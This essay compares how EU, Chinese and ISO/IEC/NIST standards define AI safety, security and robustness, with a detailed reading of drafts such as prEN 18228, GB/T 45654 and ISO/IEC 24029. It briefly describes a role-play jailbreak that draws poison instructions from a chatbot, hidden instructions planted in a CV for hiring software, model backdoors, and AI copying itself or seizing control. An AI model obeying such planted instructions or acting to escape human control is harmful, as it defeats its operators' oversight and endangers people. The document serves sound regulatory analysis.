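The Code has limited legal weight. Companies can rely on it to show that they meet their duties, but recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Harmonised standards do, and so do common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself if suitable standards are lacking. The procedure for a harmonised standard, which starts from Article 40 of the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*), has five steps:

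1. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that covers the Act's requirements.
2. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standard.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission reviews it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a substantive check of whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
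5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard has been cited, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An authority can still rebut this presumption by showing that the system falls short. Companies may prove compliance some other way, but they then have to persuade the authority without the presumption. According to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21's current drafts concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have the Code instead, which doesn't give them the presumption.

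Standards drafters can't overrule the Act's definitions, but they can add to them. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228, copies this definition almost word for word and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", a point Guide 51 had left open. If the Commission cites the standard with this note, a provider that has considered only unintentional misuse will struggle to claim that it followed the standard.

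In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the third step. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets them skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive and leave any comments for the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a national body may spot a bad definition during the enquiry and still see it published uncorrected. The Commission's review would then be the last chance to catch it before it gained legal force.

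### Why ISO/IEC's texts would not do

JTC 21's remit includes considering the international AI standards, but it faced two obstacles to adopting them unchanged. Article 40 directs drafters only to those that are "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". The larger obstacle was the meaning of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the objectives of the organisation using the standard. ISO/IEC's guidance on AI risk builds on ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society, but lets them set their own objectives.

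If a bank's loan-scoring software wrongly rejects 200 applicants a year, the risk that counts under the AI Act is the risk to those applicants, not to the bank. Suppose a repair would cost two million euros, and the bank expects complaints to cost it 50,000. A manager who considered only the risk to the bank could sensibly leave the fault alone.

The scope of prEN 18228 therefore excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Its approach comes from product safety, and the drafters took some of its definitions from documents on medical devices. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Guide 51 tied tolerable risk to the values of society, whereas under prEN 18228 the provider makes the first judgement. This is especially awkward for fundamental rights, because equality law does not usually set a tolerable rate of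 discrimination. An informative annex covers acceptability criteria for interferences with rights.

The draft is also narrower than Guide 51 because it covers damage to property or the environment only when this can affect people's health, safety or rights. Guide 51 counts such damage as harm in itself. If an AI system ruined an empty warehouse, that would be harm under Guide 51 and perhaps a serious incident under the Act, but prEN 18228 might not cover the risk.

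CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), mixes the two traditions. It takes its main definition from a recital of the Act. Cybersecurity for AI systems means the activities that keep a system resilient when "malicious third parties" exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves or to undermine its security properties. This definition leaves out floods and carelessness by staff, both of which threaten information security as ISO/IEC understand it.

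But the drafters also borrowed from the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, and they define a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises, or could compromise, confidentiality, integrity or availability, whether or not anyone acted maliciously. If an employee mistakenly leaves a model's weights on a public server, that is a cybersecurity incident, even though preventing such mistakes is not obviously part of "cybersecurity" under the draft's main definition. A note on cybersecurity risk, also taken from ISO/IEC 27000, still describes threats that "cause harm to an organization". The drafters copied the borrowed definitions out in full, so these definitions don't depend on the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which dropped most of its terms.

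### The drafts and the new deadlines

Of the four main standards, only the one on quality management was finished by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Trustworthiness, in three parts: logging, transparency and human oversight | Part 1 at enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
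| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | At enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026 |

The dates for the trustworthiness standard come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The standard's division into three parts is recent, and the May draft of the risk standard, prEN 18228, still refers to a single part that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Unless JTC 21 updates that reference, readers of the finished risk standard will look in the wrong document for two of the three subjects.

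The final vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026. A catalogue entry from that time marks the standard "Not Harmonized", but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* calls it a harmonised standard and dates its entry into force to 14 October. Companies should still check for it in the Official Journal, because neither adoption nor entry into force creates the presumption of conformity.

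In the Digital Omnibus, legislators postponed the high-risk requirements and gave late standards as one reason. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the logging standard comes out on schedule, there will be about six months before the first deadline for the Commission to review and cite it and for companies to put it into practice.

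The Digital Omnibus offers another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the Act. Under certain conditions, a new paragraph in Article 42 counts a high-risk system as meeting those requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Some companies may therefore never need prEN 18282 or its definition of cybersecurity.

### ETSI's security baseline

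ETSI finished its standard sooner. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, has been a European standard since December 2025. An Estonian catalogue entry for it lists no associated EU directive or regulation, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The standard has 13 principles, which cover the stages from design to disposal. It describes AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity", but its list of terms does not define AI security, cybersecurity or safety.

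Security in this sense does not cover harmful outputs as such. Two provisions, both recommendations, deal with checking what a model produces. Developers should make sure that outputs don't let people reverse-engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4), and don't give people "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1). No provision requires or recommends checking whether an output could help someone hurt people. The list of terms includes guardrails, which are rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour for safety and other aims, but the provisions mention them only among the things that developers should document.

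The ETSI standard can still cover harmful outputs indirectly. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as one that uses specially crafted inputs to make a model produce "errors or unintended outcomes", and provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers to design systems that withstand such attacks. A poison recipe that a user obtains from a chatbot through role play is arguably an unintended outcome. If the chatbot gives the same recipe to someone who simply asks for it, the provision doesn't apply because there has been no attack. A developer could therefore conform to the standard, and truthfully call its chatbot secure, even if the chatbot answered every dangerous question that users asked directly.

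### The three cases under the European texts

In case (a), the software that missed the pedestrian in the fog is a safety component under both halves of the definition. If she dies or is badly hurt, the crash also fits the definition of a serious incident. But most of the AI Act does not apply to cars, which are among the products (Annex I, Section B) that have their own safety laws. The EU plans to add requirements to those laws that match the Act's. ETSI's security standard may be relevant too, because provision 5.1.2-2 also requires systems to withstand "unexpected inputs", which could include fog.

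Case (b), the stolen weights, is a security matter in all the European texts that deal with theft. ETSI requires proportionate protection for confidential weights. prEN 18282 classifies model theft as a confidentiality attack, although it leaves the ordinary protection of servers to other standards. The theft alone is probably not a serious incident under the Act, unless losing the secret counts as serious harm to property. Under the Code of Practice, however, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of them.

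The jailbreak in case (c) again falls under both safety and cybersecurity. The Code makes resistance to jailbreaks part of safety, and prEN 18228 would treat the conversation as foreseeable misuse, which now expressly includes intentional misuse. ETSI classes it as an adversarial attack. prEN 18282 calls it "direct prompt injection", an attack that gives a system crafted instructions that push it away from its intended use.

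The Digital Omnibus offers some evidence that legislators prefer the word "safety" for resistance to determined users. It bans the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". According to recital 12, those measures must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them. But if a company builds its chatbot into a high-risk system for a hospital and wants to use both JTC 21 standards, it will have to address the same jailbreak twice, as misuse in its risk management and as an attack in its cybersecurity work.

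## What does the Chinese word anquan cover in AI standards?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "cybersecurity", so Chinese committees don't have to choose between them whenever they write a requirement, as the European committees did. People use it for seat belts, bank vaults and national borders. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are about as broad. But many foreign developers read the Chinese standards in English, so a translator has had to choose between the two English words.

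Chinese writers can narrow *anquan* by putting another word in front of it:

- *wangluo anquan* (网络安全), literally "network anquan", is the usual term for cybersecurity
- *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is the protection of data against leaks, theft and improper use
- *neirong anquan* (内容安全), or content anquan, means keeping illegal or harmful material out of what a service publishes or generates
- *gongneng anquan* (功能安全) is functional safety in the engineers' sense

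"AI anquan" is wider than traditional network and data anquan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, distinguishes it from both in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI anquan. According to the report, the risks of AI anquan take more varied forms, its defences are less mature, and it is harder to test.

In practice, the compounds are used less precisely. TC260's full name describes it as the committee on *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), and its national standards on generative AI carry the heading "Cybersecurity technology". This heading is a better guide to who wrote a standard than to what it covers. The main generative AI standard, for example, has much more about discriminatory and politically forbidden text than about hackers.

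### What the translators chose

TC260 used "safety" for anquan in the English title of its main guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Three national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 use "security" for the same word. China's market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued all three. *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) applies to whole services, such as chatbots. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers training data, and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the labels that people or programs attach to data.

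Outside translators have often used "security" where the Chinese bodies' own English has "safety", or the reverse. Mark's law-firm article *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024) uses "security" where TC260 used "safety". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, replaced "security" with "safety" in its translation of SAMR and SAC's standard on services, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET also translated the draft training-data standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, but by May 2026 it was calling the finished version "Security Specifications".

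| Document | Chinese title | Official English | Other translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | 人工智能安全治理框架 | Safety | Security (Mark) |
| GB/T 45654, services | 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | Security | Safety (CSET) |
| GB/T 45652, training data | 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范 | Security | Safety for the draft, then Security (CSET) |
| GB/T 45674, data labelling | 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范 | Security | Safety (CSET) |

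The official titles may differ because they were written for different readers. TC260 wrote the framework partly to promote a Chinese government initiative on global AI governance, and foreign governments were using the phrase "AI safety" in 2024. The national standards belong to a cybersecurity series that has its own English vocabulary. But TC260 isn't consistent even within the framework, where a list of principles for "AI safety governance" includes a commitment to "sustainable security".

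In a translator's note, CSET explained that it chose "safety" because GB/T 45654 is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. That is only partly right, because the standard also requires providers to check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and to watch for malicious inputs. CSET does use "security" in the clause on separating the computers that train a model from those that run it.

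The official English can be misleading too. The standard defines "security data annotation" as labelling data so that a model learns to give safer answers, although the term sounds like labelling examples of cyber-attacks.

Chinese researchers' own English titles vary in the same way. Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing co-authored two papers in the same engineering journal that translate *anquan* differently. *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Qi and Fang) uses "safety", while *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "security". A contract that cites a Chinese standard should therefore give its number, since the English title may differ between translations.

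### Risks in the technology and risks in its use

Framework 1.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its application, and it doesn't need to separate safety from security. The inherent risks lie in models, data or computer systems. TC260 sorts the application risks into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

Inherent risks and application risks both include accidents and attacks. Among the inherent risks, made-up answers are accidents and the theft of model parameters is an attack. Application risks include an office worker pasting business secrets into a chatbot and a criminal using AI to write phishing emails. The division is more useful for deciding who should act than for separating accidents from attacks, since developers can deal with many of the inherent risks but often can't control how people use the product.

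The framework also covers matters that few English speakers would call "safety" or "security". The inherent risks it lists include "technology barriers and export restrictions" that other countries might use to cut off chips and software, so US limits on selling chips to China are a matter of AI anquan.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the framework is not binding, but that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes two main changes. Version 2.0 adds a third category of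 "derivative" risks, which covers the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also adds a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also had all three categories. Version 1.0 had only two, although it mentioned upheaval in employment and education as an ethical risk of application.

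### Weapons and loss of control

The framework has covered catastrophic risks since version 1.0, which warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. But TC260 put the risk of AI seizing control last on its list and classed it as an ethical risk of application.

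Version 2.0 goes further on both. It explains that training data may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and that extremists could get more of it through systems that look up documents while they answer. Sheehan and Singer quote one remedy, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, which version 1.0 already included in almost the same words.

The changes on loss of control are more substantial. Version 2.0 has a new principle on preventing it, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) quotes a warning that sudden leaps in intelligence "cannot be excluded", and discusses it among the derivative risks. The risk seems closer to the inherent ones, though, because a model can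 copy itself to another server without mass adoption or a careless user.

"Loss of control" also has no established definition for AI in Chinese literature, according to Tsinghua CISS's bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Version 1.0 uses the phrase for AI that fails after an attack or improper use in areas such as energy and transport. Version 2.0 applies it to weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands and to AI that competes with humans for power. A developer that promised to prevent "loss of control" would have to say which of these it meant.

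The framework doesn't show how much priority these risks get in practice. Sheehan and Singer observe that control over political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

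Official interest appears to have grown since then. In February 2026 CAICT added "frontier safety" to its tests of AI models, which previously covered content, adversarial and application safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the new part includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. Later that month it covered version 3.0 of TC260's framework, so citations of the framework now need to give the version.

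### Thirty-one risks

GB/T 45654 has more practical force than the framework. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It is a recommended standard, but one of its stated purposes is to support the registration of these services with the authorities.

GB/T 45654 doesn't define *anquan*. It defines seven terms itself and otherwise relies on GB/T 25069, an information security glossary. It takes only the definition of "classification model" (a program that sorts inputs into categories) from GB/T 41867 (2022), China's general terminology standard for AI. GB/T 45654 cites the security glossary without a date, so the latest edition always applies, and a new edition could change what the standard's terms mean without anyone revising the standard. The European drafters avoided this problem by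 copying out the definitions they borrowed.

Providers can learn what *anquan* means in practice from Appendix A, which lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or region of origin
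- five commercial violations, including breach of copyright and unfair competition
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to physical or mental health, defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical information: content that is badly wrong, and content that is not badly wrong but doesn't help the user

No ISO/IEC or NIST definition of safety mentions harm to a nation's image or political system. Only one of the 31 items explicitly concerns injury to health, which is central to Guide 51. Few English speakers would call an answer unsafe because it was unhelpful.

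The appendix is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements itself, but the requirements depend on it. Providers must ensure that a minimum share of a model's outputs contains none of the 31 risks. They must also reject a source of training data if too much of a sample contains any of the first 29. The issuing bodies could therefore change what providers have to do by editing the appendix.

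Under the standard, a chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, but it must answer all others. The suggested test questions that it should not refuse include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't meet the standard by making its chatbot refuse to talk about politics.

The 31 risks include the promotion of terrorism, but they don't include loss of control or weapons, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. TC260 based the standard on a 2024 document, an early draft of which had mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks.

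### Where the three cases fall

All three invented cases fall under anquan, so a Chinese committee can deal with them without first deciding whether they concern safety or security, though it still has to decide which provisions apply.

Framework 1.0 has two risk categories that fit the car that hits a pedestrian in fog (case a). It classes trouble with "complex and changing operational environments" as an inherent risk, and bad decisions by self-driving cars as a real-world risk of application. The second item mentions the personal safety of users. The pedestrian wasn't a user, but TC260 presumably didn't mean to exclude her. GB/T 45654 doesn't apply because the car's software generates no content for the public.

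TC260 treats the theft of model weights (case b) as an inherent risk and lists lost business secrets and infringed intellectual property among the results. GB/T 45654 never mentions weights. Its closest requirement is to keep the training environment separate to prevent leaks and improper access.

The jailbreak (case c) again fits several categories. The framework classes it as both an inherent weakness, since users can induce a model to misbehave, and an application risk, since AI can teach criminal techniques. Under GB/T 45654, providers must guard against malicious inputs, and poison instructions would probably count as endangering someone's health. But the rule on refusals covers only requests that are *obviously* improper. If the role play is subtle enough, a literal reader could conclude that the chatbot has to answer and that its answer would then count against the provider.

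### A hidden policy difference or a practical merger?

Critics could say that using the one word *anquan* obscures a difference in policy. When a Chinese official and a British one agree to cooperate on "AI safety", the first may be thinking partly of keeping criticism of the Communist Party out of chatbots. CSET's comments on the drafts support this criticism. CSET says the training-data standard treats censorship as part of safety and security, alongside protecting people from physical harm. It also translated the 2024 draft of GB/T 45654 as SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, and judged that the draft was mainly about content the Party finds objectionable.

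CSET's summary of the draft overstates a real difference. Its examples of what the Party objects to include bullying, hate speech, defamation and breach of copyright, which many other governments also restrict. CSET was more careful about the 2024 document that came before the draft, separating widely recognised risks, such as biased algorithms, from those specific to China's censored internet. Only a few of the 31 risks in the final standard are distinctively political, though they do get extra attention. The standard suggests a list of forbidden keywords with at least 200 entries for each risk in the "core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

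It is also hard to blame the word, since Appendix A lists the political items openly. An English reader who sees only the title is more likely to be misled, whether anquan is translated as "safety" or "security". If a developer announced that its chatbot met "China's AI safety standard", customers abroad might assume that someone had checked whether it would help with biological weapons, which the standard doesn't require.

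Using the single word anquan for both safety and security can be seen as an advantage, because it lets one committee handle accidents and attacks together. ISO/IEC split this work between two subcommittees and JTC 21 split it between two drafts, while TC260 can cover hallucinations, backdoors and malicious inputs in a single standard.

That saves effort, but it makes it easier to overlook how differently accidents and attacks behave. The main test in GB/T 45654 is the share of sampled answers that are free of the listed risks. Like any average, it suits ordinary failures better than attacks. The standard requires providers to monitor for attacks, but under its suggested methods, assessors check this by looking at documents and logs, and don't attack the model to see whether the defences work.

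A committee also doesn't need a word like *anquan* to combine safety and security. The EU's Code of Practice covers both in one chapter, titled "Safety and Security". The word makes TC260's approach easier to describe, but the committee's remit and list of risks are better guides to what Chinese providers have to do.

### WG9 and China's work in ISO/IEC

TC260's working group on AI anquan, WG9, is now extending this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The group held its third full meeting of 2026 on 18 July at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to a Sina news item, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), members discussed a planned standard on basic anquan requirements for agents. They also voted on moving six guidance documents to the comment stage. These cover broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government services, and Sina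 expected public consultation to follow soon.

The standard on agents is likely to matter most because it will be mandatory. An agent might delete a company's files by mistake, let a hacker take it over, or get round its operator's controls without being told to. *Anquan* covers all of these, so developers will need to read the individual requirements, not just the title, to learn which of them they have to prevent.

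Chinese experts also help write international standards, where the working language is English and they have to choose between "safety" and "security". On 24 November 2026 Sun Wei, an official at SAMR, said China was leading 29 projects on foundational AI standards in ISO and IEC and promoting another 49 for particular industries. Fu (2026) reports in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* that the 29 focus on areas such as data governance, interaction between people and machines, and *anquan kexin* (安全可信), which could mean "safe and trustworthy" or "secure and trustworthy".

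Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft. Other national bodies can object and vote against it, but the influence can still be considerable. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024), a data quality standard from a Chinese-led project, as an important reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. Chinese officials have also published foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards and are having 78 translated into 12 languages.

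## Is robustness a matter of safety or of security?

A robust system keeps performing when its conditions or inputs change. A failure looks like a safety problem if rain caused the change and a security problem if an attacker did. ISO/IEC and NIST use "robustness" for both. The EU's AI Act, on the most natural reading, uses it only for errors and faults and puts attacks under cybersecurity.

### What each definition covers

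An older definition, from general software engineering, describes robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly given "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes it from the 2010 vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. The definition gives testers a rough starting point, such as typing letters into a number field. But it may not cover an image subtly altered to fool a classifier, because the image is still valid and the environmental conditions aren't stressful.

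ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which includes attacks. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), which lists the qualities of good AI systems, replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", according to arc42, a website on software quality. It does so because software engineers usually take "performance" to mean speed. ISO/IEC 25059 also makes robustness part of reliability, which the parent standard, ISO/IEC 25010, lists separately from safety and security.

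NIST's AI Risk Management Framework takes its definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), which refers to "a variety of circumstances" instead of "any". This is a much weaker requirement, since a developer could meet it by testing three kinds of weather and no attacks. NIST adds that a robust system should limit harm to people in unexpected settings, so a driverless car that pulls over in fog does better than one that drives on. The framework discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", again separately from safety and security, but NIST's taxonomy of attacks uses "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate manipulation.

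The meaning of resilience is even less settled. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as the ability to recover quickly after an incident. A system that crashes and restarts within a minute is resilient in this sense but not robust. NIST's definition also includes withstanding the incident, so it overlaps with robustness. The draft standard ISO/IEC 9837 on the resilience of systems (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers internal faults as well as the effects of losing or disclosing data, so "resilience" doesn't separate accidents from attacks either.

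The Chinese term for robustness, *lubangxing* (鲁棒性), imitates the sound of the English word. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 describes poor robustness as susceptibility to changing environments or to "malicious interference", and then lists adversarial attacks as a separate risk. An image altered to fool a model fits both entries. The overlap matters little because *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the framework doesn't attach different duties to the two entries.

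### Why "any circumstances" cannot be tested

Taken literally, the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of robustness describes no existing system, because every system fails in some circumstances. A camera, for example, can't recognise a pedestrian when its lens is covered. Nobody can list every circumstance either, so whoever applies the definition first has to narrow the circumstances it covers.

Researchers usually narrow it with a distance, written ε (epsilon). Let *x* be an image and *f*(*x*) the label that a classifier gives it. The classifier is locally robust at *x* if

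*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the label stays the same for every image within distance ε of the original. One common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, an attacker may make each pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, which people would hardly notice.

This still allows too many images to test one by one. A 100-by-100 greyscale image has 10,000 pixels, each of which can take up to 17 values, so the number of combinations has more than 12,000 digits. But the set is precisely defined, so the claim is either true or false, and mathematicians can sometimes settle it without testing every image. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes the procedure for neural networks. The developer writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in the same terms and runs a program that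 returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. According to the standard, these methods can be hard to scale to large networks.

Testing the claim by attacking the classifier takes less computation. A single altered image within ε that changes the label refutes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because a better attacker might succeed.

The neighbourhood can also include changes other than pixel changes, such as rotations. In one example in ISO/IEC 24029-2, a network correctly labels a picture "car" and must give the same label to every version rotated by up to five degrees. This guarantee covers only that picture. A global guarantee would cover all possible inputs. That is more feasible for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft than for one that reads raw pixels, because each input to the collision system has a meaning and a sensible range.

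A bad classifier can also pass such a test. One that labelled everything "car" would satisfy the formula for any ε. The formula captures what standards committees call stability, but robustness also requires correct answers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Sensitivity can be desirable, since the output should change when a "30" on a road sign becomes an "80". However, a note to the definition of sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the change in input is informative. The 2022 draft had the opposite, so this is presumably an editing mistake.

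A small ε doesn't help much with two of the three invented cases. The fog in case (a) can change every pixel far more than an invisible alteration would. In case (c), the long role play that gets poison instructions out of a chatbot isn't close to the blunt question by any obvious measure of distance, and nobody wants the chatbot to answer every similar question in identical words. Case (b) doesn't raise the issue, because stealing the weights doesn't change how well the model works.

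### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. Testers have to specify which aspect of performance should hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on how the system is used. A filter that picks out videos suitable for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it rejects some harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if the detector catches most thieves. Testers therefore need a different performance measure for each system before they can check whether performance has dropped.

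A comparison of two medical studies shows that a buyer learns little from the word "robustness" alone. In one, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and checked whether it could still detect signs of tuberculosis in American X-rays. Both teams measured robustness with the same statistic, calculated before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays. A hospital that ranked the two networks by that statistic would be comparing one's resistance to sabotage with the other's ability to cope with a new population.

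Tamponi and colleagues conclude that general standards won't be enough. They call for field-specific standards, backed by a shared collection of tests that experts keep up to date. These standards would help buyers most in fields where there is agreement on the main dangers. They would take years to develop, but a general standard could require developers to disclose their choices in the meantime.

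The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated 8 December 2025, repeats the phrase "any circumstances" but requires the developer to define the system's domain, meaning the inputs it is meant to handle, and the changes it should withstand. It defines stability as the ability to produce the same output "under specified perturbations on input". Specifying the perturbations makes a claim of stability testable.

The draft separates in-domain robustness from robustness outside the domain. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is an in-domain problem and an Austrian speaker is outside the domain. A different mix of familiar inputs also counts as outside the domain. Suppose the software gets 96% of women's sentences right and 90% of men's. With equal numbers of each, it scores 93%, but if men make up 80% of the speakers, it scores 91.2%, even though its accuracy for each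 group hasn't changed. The draft lists adversarial robustness, which means giving correct answers to inputs slightly altered to mislead the system, among the in-domain properties, so SC 42 regards attacks as a matter of robustness.

For tests based on a drop in performance, the developer must set a threshold in advance and justify it in writing. The system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is smaller than the threshold. This stops developers from changing the threshold after a bad result, but the draft gives no numerical limits, and a developer who wanted an easy pass could choose a generous threshold or a narrow domain. Developers can also achieve robustness by organisational means, such as having the system detect trouble and hand control to a person. A car whose sensors didn't work in fog might qualify if it reliably detected the fog and a driver was ready to take over.

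### How the AI Act divides the idea

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. It says cybersecurity measures must address threats including corrupted training data (data poisoning) and inputs designed to cause mistakes (adversarial examples). The Act uses "resilient" in both paragraphs but defines neither resilience nor robustness.

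*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reads paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. It also shows that this division fits badly with other texts. The EU's Cybersecurity Act does not limit cybersecurity to deliberate attacks. Recital 27 of the AI Act, which draws on ethics guidelines from 2019, treats resistance to people who try to alter a system as part of "technical robustness and safety".

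Other sources vary in whether and how they combine the two. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats all of Article 15 as "technical robustness and safety" and lists adversarial attacks alongside broken components. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises companies that cybersecurity contributes to robustness by protecting a system from attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses robustness, when discussing misuse, to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to subvert its safeguards, though it deals with accidental failures elsewhere. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring software, asks for separate robustness and cybersecurity thresholds.

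Nolte and colleagues have the better reading of the law, because paragraph 5 names adversarial examples and a recital can't override it. But intent is an awkward way to sort failures. A car's network can misread a road sign in the same way whether the mark on it is mud or a prankster's paint. A job applicant who hides instructions to a hiring program in a CV is also hard to classify. The applicant is authorised to submit a CV but not to steer the ranking, so lawyers could disagree about whether this is an attack by an "unauthorised" third party or an inconsistency arising from "interaction with natural persons", which paragraph 4 covers.

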